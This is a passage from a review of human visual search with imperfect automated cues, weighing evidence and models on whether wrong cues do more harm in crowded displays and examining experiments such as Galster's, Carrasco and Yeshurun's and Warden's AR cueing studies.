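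Warden and colleagues conclude that the cue that helps most when right does the most harm when wrong. They cite a 2001 experiment by Yeh and Wickens in which soldiers used a cue that was right 85% of the time. An arrow in a headset helped them more than a hand-held display when it was right, and caused more trouble when it marked something that was not a target. In the toy-block experiment, however, the picture, unlike the arrow, let people compare the target directly with what they saw and did not point to any object. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people checked less with the arrow because they trusted it more or because checking was harder.

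### Cues from a real detector and cues to empty ground

The researchers in these experiments decided in advance when the cue would be wrong, but wrong cues can also do harm when nobody has planned the errors. Another headset experiment, with 53 people in two groups, used cues from YOLOv5, a machine learning model that detects objects in images. The cues were always right for one group and right 88.9% of the time for the other. Cues could improve performance and shorten searches compared with no cue, but people with imperfect cues did much worse than people with perfect ones, and wrong cues often misled them.

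More recently, Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, tested whether a second cue would protect people. One cue gave the target's general direction and the other its exact position. The experiments used a wide desktop display, a headset and a moving virtual scene. Two cues helped most in the headset, whose narrow field of view hid part of the scene. People tended to follow wrong cues in all three experiments, slightly more so with two cues. They also tended to miss a more important target that the aid never marked, although this was only a trend.

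Warden, Dawkins and Johnson (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing*, analysed data from 35 people who searched for objects such as bottles and rocks in scenes that were 157 degrees wide and held 18 objects each. The cues were always right in one half of the experiment and wrong on 17% of trials in the other. Reliable single cues saved about four seconds and cut errors by almost 19 percentage points compared with no cue.

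On the error trials, the target was still in the scene, but the cue pointed to an empty place. People should not mistake bare ground for a bottle, so this test is closer to Moher's than to those with look-alikes. People made more errors with wrong cues than with right ones, and the increase was similar for one cue and for two. When there were two, both pointed to the same wrong place, so people could not use the second to catch the error in the first. The analysis of wrong cues left out the trials with no cue, so it cannot show whether wrong cues made people perform worse than they did unaided.

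### Comparing the losses

The table lists the experiments with figures for all three conditions. It gives the share of targets people found for Moher and Kunar, and the share of correct answers for Warden. Kunar's unaided figures come from separate experiments.

| | No aid | Right cue | Wrong cue | Change with a wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moher and colleagues, 75% cue | 63% | 89% | 42% | −21 points |
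| Moher and colleagues, 25% cue | 63% | 84% | 62% | −1 |
| Kunar and colleagues, one type of cancer, 50% prevalence | 99.3% | 99.9% | 97.5% | −1.8 |
| Kunar and colleagues, one type of cancer, 2% prevalence | 89.8% | 94.4% | 85.2% | −4.6 |
| Kunar and colleagues, cancers among several kinds of mass, 50% prevalence | 91.5% | 97.9% | 75.2% | −16.3 |
| Kunar and colleagues, cancers among several kinds of mass, 2% prevalence | 80.0% | 97.0% | 75.6% | −4.4 |
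| Warden and colleagues, arrow | 65% | 89% | 13% | Not comparable (target absent) |
| Warden and colleagues, picture | 65% | 80% | 43% | Not comparable (target absent) |

In fair comparisons, a wrong cue lowers performance by 1 to 21 points below the unaided level. The size of the loss depends on how well people do unaided as well as on how the cue affects them. In Kunar's search for several kinds of mass, people given a wrong box found about 75% of the cancers whether targets were common or rare. The loss was much smaller when targets were rare only because unaided people found fewer cancers in that condition.

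Unaided skill also affects whether an imperfect aid helps on average. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, the aid was right 85% of the time in a fairly easy task, and people were more accurate without it.

The table provides little evidence about crowding. Moher's displays always held 12 letters and Warden's room always held 48 objects, but the targets, the cues and what counted as a wrong cue also differed. To find out whether a wrong cue does more harm among more distractors, researchers have to vary the set size while keeping the rest of the task the same.

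## Why would the cost grow with the number of distractors?

A wrong cue might do more harm in a crowded display because the searcher loses time she can't spare, accepts the cue without checking it, or gives up too soon after rejecting it. She might also have good reason to trust a cue more when there are more places to look. In numerical calculations, only lost time and early quitting are enough by themselves to make the harm grow with set size, and only up to a certain set size.

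These mechanisms are easy to compare in an imaginary search where every trial has a target. The searcher inspects the items in random order at 0.1 seconds each, never returns to one, and always recognises the target when she inspects it. She has 2 seconds, enough for 20 items, and she doesn't guess. Without a cue, she always finds the target when there are 10 or 20 items. She finds it on 20/30 of trials, or 67%, when there are 30.

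These numbers are illustrative but plausible. Galster's displays stayed up for 2.5 seconds, which leaves about 2 seconds for searching if the response takes half a second. For search speed, *Covert-attention shifting superseded* (Kieras and Meyer, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people looked for a 2 among 5s drawn in the style of a digital clock. Each extra item added 95 milliseconds to the time people took to answer that there was no 2.

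The table gives the share of targets that the searcher reaches when the cue marks a distractor.

| | 10 items | 20 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Wrong cue costs 0.3 seconds | 100% | 89% | 59% |
| She follows the cue unchecked on 30% of trials | 70% | 70% | 47% |
| She stops after nine more items | 100% | 47% | 31% |

### Lost time

Suppose a wrong cue delays her by 0.3 seconds, the time it takes to go to the marked item, reject it and start searching the rest. That leaves 1.7 seconds, enough to inspect 17 more items. The target is among the 9, 19 or 29 items she has not yet inspected, so she finds it on all trials in the smallest display, 17/19 of trials in the middle one and 17/29 in the largest. Compared with no cue, her success rate falls by 0, 11 and 8 percentage points.

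The loss is zero as long as the searcher has time to spare. It is largest at about 20 items, where an unaided searcher only just finishes. With more items it shrinks, because three missed inspections matter less when she could not have inspected the whole display anyway. At 60 items it would be under 5 points.

This mechanism therefore predicts a modest loss that rises and then falls as the number of distractors grows. A wrong cue would have to waste about half a second to lower accuracy by 20 points among 20 items. Without a deadline, the lost time would not cause any misses and would only slow people by the same 0.3 seconds at every set size.

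### Following the cue without checking

Now suppose that the searcher accepts the marked item without checking it properly on 30% of trials and ignores the cue on the rest. When she follows a wrong cue, she loses whatever chance she had of finding the target. The loss is therefore the rate of following times the unaided hit rate. This comes to 30 points among 10 or 20 items and 20 points (0.3 × 67) among 30. The loss does not grow with set size, and it shrinks once the unaided search starts to fail.

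The loss can grow only if people follow the cue more often when the search is harder. This is plausible, but the increase has to be large. Between 20 and 30 items, the unaided hit rate falls by a third, so people would have to follow the cue 45% of the time instead of 30% just to keep the loss at 30 points.

It also matters on which trials people follow the cue, because following a wrong cue does harm only when it replaces a search that would have succeeded. Someone might search first and use the cue only when time runs out. In the imaginary search, she would never need the cue among 10 or 20 items and would follow it on a third of the trials with 30. Even there, wrong cues would not lower her accuracy, because she would have missed those targets anyway.

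How researchers score answers can hide this mechanism. If people only have to say whether a target is present, as in Galster's and Moher's experiments, blindly following the aid cannot lower the hit rate. Instead, it causes false alarms on trials without a target, or wrong choices when people have to point to what they found.

### Early quitting

The third possibility is that the searcher checks the marked item, rejects it, and gives up after checking nine more. In a display of 10, those nine are all the remaining items, so she loses nothing. She covers 9/19 of the remaining items in a display of 20 and 9/29 in a display of 30, which puts her 53 and 36 percentage points below an unaided searcher. Of the three mechanisms, only this one produces a large loss in crowded displays and none in small ones. But its loss also peaks and then shrinks as displays grow, because an unaided searcher misses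 a third of the targets among 30 items.

The prediction depends on her stopping after a fixed number of items. If she stopped after half the remaining items instead, she would find half the targets at every set size. The loss would then be 50 points among 10 or 20 items and only 17 among 30. So whether early quitting makes crowded displays more dangerous depends on how people decide when to stop.

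Chun and Wolfe proposed an influential answer, a model that Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) describe in detail in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*. A quick first look at the display gives each item a priority, based partly on how much it resembles the target. The person then inspects items one at a time in order of priority, and answers "absent" when no remaining item has enough priority to be worth inspecting. This stopping point is called the *quitting threshold*. The person becomes more selective after each correct "absent" and inspects fewer items on the next trial, but inspects more after a miss.

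In this model, people have to find out when they have missed something, but Becker and colleagues point out that this rarely happens outside the laboratory. Someone who fails to find the scissors in a drawer assumes they aren't there. People do notice how long it takes to find things, so Becker and colleagues suspected that this experience sets the threshold instead.

One experiment tested the idea by controlling when the target appeared. People looked for a C with a gap at the top among 24 small Cs while a camera tracked their eyes. Every trial began without a target. On half of the trials, the computer waited 2 seconds in one block or 4 seconds in the other, then added a target where the person's next eye movement landed. The 38 people found targets 1.85 seconds sooner in the 2-second block. They also gave up 0.65 seconds sooner on trials without a target, although the displays looked the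 same in both blocks and they got no feedback.

A mostly reliable cue should have a similar effect, since it lets people find most targets almost at once. In the imaginary search, an unaided person's successful searches take an average of 0.55 seconds among 10 items and 1.05 seconds among 20 or 30. With a cue that is right 80% of the time, and if the only loss is the 0.1 seconds spent on the marked item, the averages are about 0.20 seconds for 10 items, 0.30 for 20 and 0.24 for 30. These successes give her little reason to search longer in a crowded display. If she bases her quitting threshold on them, she may well stop after a similar number of items at every set size, which makes the loss grow as distractors are added.

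This is a conjecture, and Becker's experiment suggests it could explain only part of a large loss, because people's stopping time changed only about a third as much as their finding time had. The experiment also can't show how many misses earlier stopping would cause, because the computer brought the target to wherever people were looking, and the hit rate was about the same in both blocks (68% and 71%).

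*How did I miss that?* is a closer parallel for misses. People searched for several targets at once. Some targets were specific objects, which are quick to find, and others could be any member of a category, which takes longer. People missed a relatively high proportion of the category targets, as one would expect if they had learned from the easy targets to stop too soon. A fallible cue similarly makes the targets it marks easier to find than those it leaves unmarked. Moher and colleagues found this early quitting with a 75% cue, but they did not vary the number of items, which was always 12.

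### Stopping and set size

Even without a cue, people don't extend their searches enough to make up for a larger display. In the data that Kieras and Meyer reanalysed, people took longer to answer "absent" when there were more items, but they also missed more targets. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* discusses a similar result by Dukewich and Klein. Response times rose less steeply with set size when people only had to say whether a target was present than when they had to locate or identify one that was always there. People probably gave up on larger displays before they found the target, so their longest searches dropped out of the averages.

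Kieras and Meyer modelled such misses with a simulated person whose sight is sharp only near the centre of gaze. The simulation moves its gaze to the nearest item that could still be the target and answers "absent" once every item looks like a distractor. In one task, it searched for a red vertical bar among green vertical and red horizontal ones, in displays of 3 to 18 bars. Bars seen out of the corner of the eye often appeared to have the wrong combination of colour and direction, so the simulation had to double-check apparent targets, which made its "absent" answers far too slow. It matched people's times and errors well only after Kieras and Meyer limited it to three eye movements. Three are often enough for a few bars but not for 18, so the limit makes misses rise with set size.

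A wrong cue could do extra harm under such a limit. Someone who allows herself three eye movements and uses one on the marked distractor has only two left. She may still finish a small display, but she will leave more of a large one unexamined. This resembles lost time, but because she set the limit herself, giving her longer to look would not help unless she also raised it.

The search for a 2 among 5s, however, did not fit a single limit, because Kieras and Meyer would have needed a different one for at least three of the four set sizes. They instead explained the misses by *crowding*, in which items close together in peripheral vision blend into each other, so a 2 may pass for another 5. Experimenters usually add items without enlarging the display, which packs them more tightly. In Kieras and Meyer's reconstruction, when someone looked at the centre, each item would have had on average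 0.1 interfering neighbours in a display of 3 items and 1.1 in a display of 18. Misses can therefore rise with set size even if nobody stops searching early. Crowding affects people with and without a cue, but it might make a wrong cue more harmful if the cue leads people to judge the other items without looking directly at them.

Early quitting can also happen in small displays. In *Delayed onsets are not necessary for generating distractor quitting thresholds effects*, Lawrence, Paas and colleagues (2023) showed people six bars, and on half of the trials one of them was a large red bar that was never the target. When it appeared, people answered "absent" about 0.1 seconds sooner and missed 10.5% of the targets instead of 8.5%. The red bar was not a cue, but the result suggests that the quitting threshold depends on more than the number of items. In Chun and Wolfe's model, even a display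 of six can contain a target that doesn't look promising enough to inspect. It is therefore more realistic to expect early quitting to cause a small loss of accuracy in small displays and a larger one in crowded displays.

### Trusting the cue more in a larger display

In the imaginary search, one look was enough to identify an item, but the evidence in real searches is often ambiguous. When it is, it makes sense to take the cue's reliability into account. Researchers study this with an *ideal observer*, a mathematical model that combines visual evidence with information about the cue to make as few errors as possible.

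Eckstein, Shimozaki and Abbey (2002) applied such a model to a simple task in *The footprints of visual attention in the Posner cueing paradigm*. Four people judged whether one of two blurred blobs, shown among random specks, was slightly stronger than the other. When there was a stronger blob (the target), a cue marked its place 80% of the time. The model weights evidence from the marked place by 0.8 and evidence from the other place by 0.2. Although its input is equally clear from both places, it detects more targets at the marked one, by a margin close to that of the four people.

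To see whether people also perceived the marked blob differently, the researchers averaged the random specks from trials on which people wrongly reported a target. These averages show which patterns people mistook for a target. The patterns had much the same shape at both places but were stronger at the marked place, which suggests that people gave that place more weight without seeing it any better.

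Weighting is probably only part of the explanation. Hawkins and colleagues found lower sensitivity after wrong cues even though an arrow pointed to the box observers had to judge. Those observers had no reason to mix in evidence from the other boxes, so a difference in weights doesn't easily explain the result.

The ideal observer becomes more interesting with many items. If the cue marks the target with probability v, the remaining probability is spread over N − 1 other places. As Vincent (2015), in *Bayesian accounts of covert selective attention*, sets it out, each of them has a chance of (1 − v)/(N − 1) of holding the target. Before the observer looks at anything, the odds of the marked place against any one other place are therefore

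v(N − 1)/(1 − v)

If a cue is right 80% of the time, the odds that the target is the cued item rather than a particular unmarked item are 36 to 1 among 10 items, 76 to 1 among 20 and 116 to 1 among 30. The odds rise because the same 20% chance of error is spread over more unmarked items. Even an ideal observer therefore needs about three times as much evidence to choose a particular unmarked item among 30 as among 10.

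Eckstein, Mack and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking human visual attention*, give the rule for two places. The observer chooses the marked place if

x_c + (1/d′) ln(p_c/p_u) > x_u

where x_c and x_u are the strength of the evidence at the marked and unmarked places, and p_c and p_u are the chances that each holds the target. The marked place gets a head start that depends on the odds. The same comparison works between the marked place and any one other place in a larger display. If d′ is 2, so that a target gives on average 2 units more evidence than a distractor, the head start is 1.8 units among 10 items, 2.2 among 20 and 2.4 among 30. An average target at an unmarked place narrowly beats an average distractor at the marked place in the smallest display and loses to it in the other two.

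The harm from wrong cues doesn't grow accordingly. The next table applies the rule to an observer who sees all the items at a glance and has to pick out a target that is always there. It assumes a d′ of 2, a cue that is right 80% of the time and independent noise at each place.

| | 10 items | 20 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 67% | 56% | 49% |
| Right cue | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong cue | 48% | 36% | 30% |

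The gap in performance between right and wrong cues grows from about 50 points to 62 and then 68 as distractors are added. Vincent also finds that the largest difference between valid and invalid cues increases with set size. But the loss from a wrong cue, compared with no cue, stays at about 20 points. Distractors hurt the unaided observer too, because noise can make any of them look like a target. So although the observer defers to the cue more in a larger display, many of the targets she misses after a wrong cue are ones she would have missed with no cue.

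If the items are easier to tell apart, with a d′ of 3, the loss is about 6 percentage points among 10 items and 7 among 20 or 30. The loss grows clearly only as a share of the targets the observer would have found unaided. With a d′ of 2, a wrong cue reduces the number she finds by 29% among 10 items and 39% among 30. Growing trust in the cue is therefore a good explanation for a widening gap between right and wrong cues, but not for a growing loss in percentage points.

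People partly resemble the ideal observer. Shimozaki, Schoonveld and Eckstein (2012), in *A unified Bayesian observer analysis for set size and cueing effects*, had four people look for a faint target in one of 2 to 8 possible places, with a main cue that was right on half of the trials with a target. A model with a single way of weighting the places predicted the effects of both the cue and set size. Once the researchers had matched the model's overall performance to the participants', it described their present-or-absent answers well. It did not describe where they looked first, because their first eye movements made poorer use of the cue than they could have.

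In its 2013 experiments, Eckstein's group compared humans, monkeys and honeybees choosing between two places. The cue influenced all three, humans the most and bees the least, but it influenced even humans less than it would an ideal observer. If people also give a cue too little weight in large displays, wrong cues should harm them less than the table suggests. This is uncertain because neither study tested more than eight places.

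### The cost of checking

The ideal observer in these models takes in the whole display at once, so it spends no extra time looking for better evidence. For a person who has to inspect items one at a time, the extra time depends on what she wants to check. Inspecting the marked item takes T, the time for one item, whatever the set size. If it is clearly a distractor, she can catch the error as quickly among 30 items as among 10.

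Searching every item except the marked one takes (N − 1)T. In the imaginary search, that is 0.9 seconds among 10 items, 1.9 among 20 and 2.9 among 30. If there is a target elsewhere, she will find it on average about halfway through. But if there is no target, or if the marked item was the target, she has to search all the other items, and among 30 items she can't finish in the 2 seconds she has.

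The time needed to search the other items matters most when a searcher has looked at the marked item and is still unsure whether it is the target. Suppose that in a display of 10 items, she thinks it worth searching the rest only if there is at least a 5% chance that the cue is wrong. If the value she places on finding a target and on a second of her time stays the same in every display, that threshold rises to about 11% with 20 items and 16% with 30, because search time grows in proportion to N − 1, the number of unmarked items. In crowded displays, she will therefore accept marked items she is less sure of, even if she trusts the cue no more than before.

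The effort of checking could explain why people would follow the cue more often as set size grows, which blind following alone does not explain. It could also encourage people to quit early when much of the search remains.

A wrong cue may add more than (N − 1)T to the search time. Warden and colleagues estimated that people took 0.29 seconds to search each object. At that rate, searching the other 47 objects in the room would take 13.6 seconds, less than half of the extra time people needed to override a wrong arrow. People may have spent some of the remaining time checking objects twice or comparing look-alikes closely.

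### Telling the mechanisms apart

A loss that grows with the number of distractors would not by itself show which mechanism causes it. Lost time and early quitting both produce this pattern, and so does blind following if people do it more often in larger displays. The size of the loss helps a little, because lost time should account for only a few points unless people are slow to reject the marked item. Other measures are better at separating the mechanisms.

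| | No target, distractor marked | Target elsewhere, people must point to it | Average time to find a target among 20 items despite a wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time | "Absent" comes later | They run out of time | 1.20 seconds |
| Following without checking | Quick false alarms | They point to the marked item at once | 1.05 seconds |
| Early quitting | "Absent" comes sooner | They say there is no target | 0.60 seconds |
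| Weighting the evidence | False alarms when the marked item looks like a target | They point to the marked item if the evidence is unclear | Depends on the evidence |

The times in the last column come from the imaginary search, which takes an unaided person 1.05 seconds. Researchers who looked only at response times for correct answers might therefore conclude that a wrong cue had done no harm, even though it had made people quit early.

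A longer time limit should prevent misses caused by lost time, but not misses that occur because people choose to stop searching. Telling people to be careful is a weaker test. Lawrence, Cochrane and colleagues (2023), in *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy*, found that stressing speed or accuracy changes how much a conspicuous distractor makes people quit early, but does not eliminate the effect.

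Eye tracking shows whether people who missed a target ever looked at it. If they quit early or lost time, they should mostly miss targets they never looked at. People who give the cue a lot of weight may look straight at the target and still choose the marked item. Those who follow the cue blindly look at little besides the marked item, and perhaps not even at that for long.

Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, used this method with 40 people. They searched displays of eight bars, which sometimes included a large red bar that was never the target. When the red bar was present, people made fewer eye movements before answering "absent" and looked at less of the display. They more often failed to look at the target, as early quitting predicts, but they also more often looked at it without reporting it. Both kinds of miss can therefore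 increase together, which makes it harder to attribute a loss to one mechanism.

People also looked at the red bar less often than at ordinary bars, so wasting an eye movement on it was not why they stopped early. A cue that is often right would presumably attract more looks, but an experiment on wrong cues should still check whether people looked at the marked item before they gave up.

Changing the cue's reliability or the similarity of the items would help identify weighting. If the cue were right 50% of the time instead of 80%, the odds in its favour would fall to a quarter at every set size, and an ideal observer would overrule it much more readily. The 0.3 seconds it takes to reject a marked distractor should hardly change. Making distractors less like the target should greatly reduce the loss from weighting, as the comparison between a d′ of 2 and a d′ of 3 shows, but it would not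 help people who never look at the marked item.

Whether researchers see the loss grow also depends on which set sizes they test. In the imaginary search, researchers who tested only 20 and 30 items would find that the loss shrinks as items are added, even if early quitting caused all of it. To see the rise, they need at least one display that people can finish searching even after a wrong cue, and another that people can finish only without a wrong cue. They also need to keep the spacing between items constant, so that crowding doesn't increase along with set size.

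## How well established is the effect of set size?

There is good evidence that a correct cue helps more on a crowded display. The evidence that a wrong cue also does more harm on a crowded display is weak, because hardly any experiment has measured that harm separately at different set sizes. The experiment that came closest to doing so found no significant harm from wrong cues in displays of 3 to 36 items, but people saw each display for less than a tenth of a second, too briefly to search it.

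### What a proper test needs

A proper test has trials with right cues, wrong cues and no cues at every set size. The unaided trials are necessary because extra distractors make a target harder to find even without a cue. The researchers then have to report accuracy on the wrong-cue trials separately for each set size.

Testing whether wrong cues do more harm in larger displays takes many trials. The loss at one set size is the difference between the hit rates without a cue and with a wrong one. Comparing the losses at two set sizes therefore combines the noise of four hit rates. Suppose all four are near 70% and the loss is really 10 percentage points larger in the bigger display. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, researchers need about 660 wrong-cue trials and 660 unaided trials at each set size, all with a target and counted over all participants. If the cue is right on 80%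 of trials with a target, they need 3,300 cued trials with a target per set size to get 660 with a wrong cue. Thirty people could each complete 110 of these, including 22 with a wrong cue. Researchers need more trials if some people follow cues much more than others.

Whether the loss grows with set size can also depend on how it is measured. Suppose a wrong cue lowers the hit rate from 90% to 80% in a small display and from 60% to 50% in a large one. The loss is 10 percentage points in both. As a share of the targets people would have found unaided, it grows from 11% to 17%. Measured by d′, with the false alarm rate held constant, it shrinks from 0.44 to 0.25. Percentage points are the natural choice if the concern is how many more targets people will miss. But a result that holds on only one scale is fragile. A large loss on crowded displays and almost none on sparse ones would be much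 more convincing.

The 2004 review describes Galster's three experiments but does not compare wrong cues with no aid at each set size. The second experiment included unaided trials and displays with 10, 20 and 30 distractors, so reanalysing its original data might provide that comparison.

### A test with displays too brief to search

Carrasco and Yeshurun (1998), in *The Contribution of Covert Attention to the Set-Size and Eccentricity Effects*, came closest to a proper test, although they were studying attention rather than automation. Eleven students looked for a red vertical line. In the harder of two tasks, the distractors were blue vertical lines and red tilted ones, so neither colour nor tilt alone identified the target. Each display had one of eight set sizes, from 3 to 36 lines, scattered over a grid of 36 positions.

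On two thirds of the trials, a small green bar flashed above one of the positions just before the lines appeared. On the other trials, a green circle in the centre of the screen served as a neutral cue. When a trial had both a bar and a target, the bar was right 80% of the time. Each student did 1,728 trials of each task. Going by the proportions in the design, 192 of these had a target and a wrong bar, or 24 at each set size.

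People were faster and more accurate after a correct bar than after the circle. After a wrong bar, they did about as well as after the circle. In the harder task, people made more errors when there were more lines, but the increase was smaller after a correct bar. The gap in accuracy between correct and wrong bars therefore grew with set size, much as it did in Galster's first experiment. It apparently grew because correct bars helped more when there were more lines. But response times rose by about 3 milliseconds with each added line, whatever the cue.

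The experiment leaves out most of what could go wrong in a real search. The lines stayed on the screen for 94 milliseconds, too short for even one eye movement, so participants could not run out of time halfway through the display or decide to stop looking. Harm could therefore grow with set size only through effects on perception or the weighing of evidence.

The neutral circle is also a doubtful baseline. A target was present on 83% of the trials with a bar but only 33% of those with a circle. Anyone who noticed this would be more likely to say "present" after a bar, and so would catch more targets even when the bar was in the wrong place. That could hide any harm done by a misplaced bar. People got feedback after every trial, and two results suggest that they learned something about these proportions, although Carrasco and Yeshurun argue that they did not know them. In the easier task,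 people made more false alarms after a bar than after a circle. In a second experiment, the bar appeared only after the lines had gone, too late to change what people had seen. The overall effect of the cue was not significant, but in the harder task people missed more targets after the circle than after a bar, whether the bar was right or wrong.

The placement of wrong bars should also have made the harm grow with set size. A wrong bar could appear above any of the 35 positions other than the target's, including empty ones. If the position was chosen at random, the bar marked a distractor only about 6% of the time in a display of 3 lines, but always in a display of 36. A marked distractor should mislead people more than a marked empty position, yet no significant harm appeared.

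The experiment by Shimozaki and colleagues on ideal observers also varied the cue and the set size, but it was too small to conclude much from about crowded displays.

### Why response times are not enough

Response times show the effect of set size most clearly. Kim and Han (2023), in *Stimulus Heterogeneity in a Task-Irrelevant Dimension Affects Selective Attention*, showed people up to eight striped patches for a tenth of a second. One patch was tilted, and people pressed a key to report which way. Before the patches appeared, a green frame marked where the tilted patch would appear on a third of the trials, a wrong place on another third, and nothing on the rest.

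In the first experiment, with 16 people and displays of 1, 2, 4 or 8 patches, responses were fastest after correct cues and slowest after incorrect ones. The effect of the cue grew with the number of patches. Two more experiments, each with 18 people and displays of 2 to 8 items, had the same result. One used coloured patches, and the other used pictures of cars, which stayed on the screen until people responded.

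Accuracy was above 95% in the first experiment, 92.5% in the second and 94.5% in the third, and it did not differ between types of trial. Wrong cues therefore slowed people down without making them miss more targets, but people had little chance to miss one, since a target was always present and they only had to report its type. The statistical test also covered right, wrong and absent cues together, so it would be significant if right cues saved more time in larger displays while the delay from wrong cues stayed the same.

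A slower response is a different harm from a missed target, and it leads to a miss only if time runs out or the person gives up. Response times alone can also be misleading. In Moher's experiment, people with the 75% cue answered "absent" sooner after a wrong circle, which would look like a benefit if we ignored the targets they missed.

Other response-time studies tested only correct cues. In *Differential effects of learned and cued feature-based attention on visual search slopes*, 25 people searched with and without a colour cue that was always correct. Each extra item added 54 milliseconds to the search with the cue and 66 without it, so the cue's benefit grew by 12 milliseconds per item. *Precuing target location in a variable set size nonsearch task* reports that extra objects affected the detection of a target even after a correct cue had shown where to look. This effect disappeared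 when people were already looking at the marked place before the objects appeared.

### Highlighting on small and large displays

Early research on computer displays started from the opposite worry, that an aid might do harm on small displays. Tan and Fisher (1987), in *Highlighting and Search Strategy Considerations in Computer-Generated Displays*, cited evidence that highlighting could slow people down when they searched for an item, at least when there were few options. They wanted partly to find out whether this also happened with many more options.

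The serial search equation shows why a small display might be the worse case. Suppose a highlight is right half the time, each item takes 0.1 seconds to inspect, and a wrong highlight wastes 0.3 seconds regardless of display size. With 4 distractors, a right highlight saves only 0.1 seconds, so the highlights slow people down by 0.1 seconds on average. With 29 distractors, a right highlight saves 1.35 seconds, so the highlights speed people up by about half a second on average.

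Philipsen's chapter on highlighting menu options, which summarises this research, reports that some forms of highlighting made performance worse when the highlight was right half of the time, but colour did not. The effect of a highlight can therefore depend on its form as well as on how often it is right.

In *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*, Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues moved from small artificial displays to realistic ones from the Space Shuttle. They compared correct, incorrect and no highlighting, a comparison missing from Galster's first experiment. They varied the type and layout of the displays but not the number of items, so the experiment does not test the effect of set size.

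### Harder searches without more items

In *Optimality and flexibility in utilizing predictive spatial cues during visual search*, Mack (2014) made the search harder by making the target fainter. Six people moved their eyes freely over an image to identify a hidden letter. In some sessions, four circles marked possible locations, and the letter was in one of them on 80% of trials. The other sessions had no circles, but the letter appeared in the same places just as often. Each kind of cued trial therefore had a matching set of unaided trials, which is a better baseline than most experiments have.

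The circles improved people's overall performance when the letters were faintest, but worsened it at the three highest of the five contrast levels. Clear letters were easy to find unaided, so a correct circle helped little, while people still often failed to identify a letter outside the circles.

In the eye-movement data, people looked at the faintest letters on about 10% of trials when those letters were outside the circles, compared with roughly 40% when there were no circles. For the clearest letters, the figures were 83% and about 95%. By this measure, a wrong cue disrupted search more when the target was hard to see, which gives some support to the idea that harm grows with difficulty. But people can look straight at a faint letter and still fail to identify it, so the drop in looking does not translate directly into errors. The result also shows how, when targets are harder to see,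 a cue can interfere more on the trials where it is wrong and still be more useful overall.

*Testing the Attentional Dwelling Hypothesis of Attentional Capture* made the search harder by making the distractors more like the target, which increased the difference in response times between right and wrong cues. Kim and Han also varied features of the items that did not matter for the task. Stripes of different widths increased the effect of the cue in displays of eight patches but not in smaller ones. Varying the colours did not change the effect for patches but increased it for cars at every set size. As in the set-size comparisons, a larger effect may mean that right cues helped more, wrong cues harmed more, or both.

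Time pressure is another rough substitute for set size because it also reduces the share of a display that people can inspect. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. Participants uncovered each image bit by bit with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they searched. In half of the experiment, an aid that was right on 85% of trials indicated whether the bag held a threat, but not where.

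People were correct on 83.7% of trials when they had 5 seconds and 90.4% when they had 10. Across both groups, they were correct on 86.3% of trials with the aid and 88.3% without it. The effect of the aid did not depend significantly on the time limit on any measure, so there was no sign that people with less time relied on it more. Earlier experiments by Rice and colleagues had found that they did. Rieger's group suggest that those experiments applied much stronger time pressure, and that their own participants had little reason to depend on an aid that was no better than they were.

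The luggage experiment was not designed to measure what happened when the aid was wrong. The aid made 16 false alarms and only two misses per person, and the researchers did not report accuracy on those trials separately. There were 90 misses in the whole experiment, far too few to compare the time limits with any confidence. The aid also did not indicate a location, so it could not draw people to the wrong part of the bag.

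Several other studies that might be cited as evidence for an effect of crowding address slightly different questions. In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman reported that experienced air traffic controllers detected a particular conflict between aircraft better without an automated detector than with an imperfect one. The traffic was heavy, but we can't tell from a failure in heavy traffic whether the imperfect detector would have impaired their detection less with fewer aircraft on the screen. Lyell and Coiera argued in a 2017 review that automation bias depends partly on how hard it is to verify an aid's output. That is consistent with the argument that people will check less when many items remain, but verifying a drug prescription, for example, can be complicated for reasons unrelated to the number of items on a display.

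Warden cites a 2003 experiment by Yeh, Merlo, Wickens and Brandenburg as evidence that graphics tied to objects in the outside world reduce the harmful effects of display clutter. Clutter here means graphics that cover part of a scene and can hide a target, rather than extra items that might be the target. Warden's own three experiments used progressively larger search fields, but the type of display also changed, so either change could explain a difference in results between the experiments.

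### Two claims with different support

The table compares the experiments that come closest to testing the effect of set size on harm from a wrong cue.

| | Set sizes | Wrong cues compared with a baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galster's first experiment | 10 or 20 distractors | Not in the 2004 review | Accuracy lower with wrong than right cues, only among 20 distractors |
| Galster's second experiment | 10, 20 or 30 distractors | Yes, but not by set size in the review | Wrong cues lowered accuracy |
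| Galster's third experiment | 10, 20 or 30 distractors | No, averaged with right cues | Location cues helped on average at every set size |
| Carrasco and Yeshurun | 3 to 36 items | Yes, with a neutral cue | No significant harm from wrong cues |
| Kim and Han | 1 to 8 items | Only in a test that also includes right cues | Effect on response time grew, accuracy did not change |

Experiments and theory both support the claim that correct cues help more in crowded displays. The benefit grew with set size in Galster's first experiment, in the errors Carrasco and Yeshurun measured, and in search times with colour cues. The serial search equation also predicts this increase, although a cue cannot remove every effect of the other items.

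There may be no adequate test of the claim that wrong cues hurt more in crowded displays. The Air Force result that inspired it is what one would expect if only the benefit of right cues grew with set size. The best test with separate figures for right and wrong cues found no sign of the effect, but it did not let people search. Early quitting and lost time are still good reasons to expect wrong cues to hurt more over some range of set sizes, so the claim could well be true for displays that people search for several seconds. But this prediction is not yet a good enough reason to leave an aid off a crowded display, where right cues help most.

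## Is following a fallible cue a mistake?

Following a fallible cue is usually not a mistake. A cue that is right often enough improves performance on average, but even someone who uses it as well as possible may do worse than unaided on the trials where it is wrong. Worse performance after wrong cues therefore does not by itself show over-reliance. People do misuse aids, but when researchers compare them with an ideal user, they mostly find that people give a reliable aid too little weight.

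### How often the cue has to be right

*Break-even reliability* is the cue reliability at which performance with the cue, averaged over valid and invalid cues, equals performance without it. If a valid cue raises the hit rate by B points and an invalid one lowers it by C points, the break-even reliability is C/(B + C).

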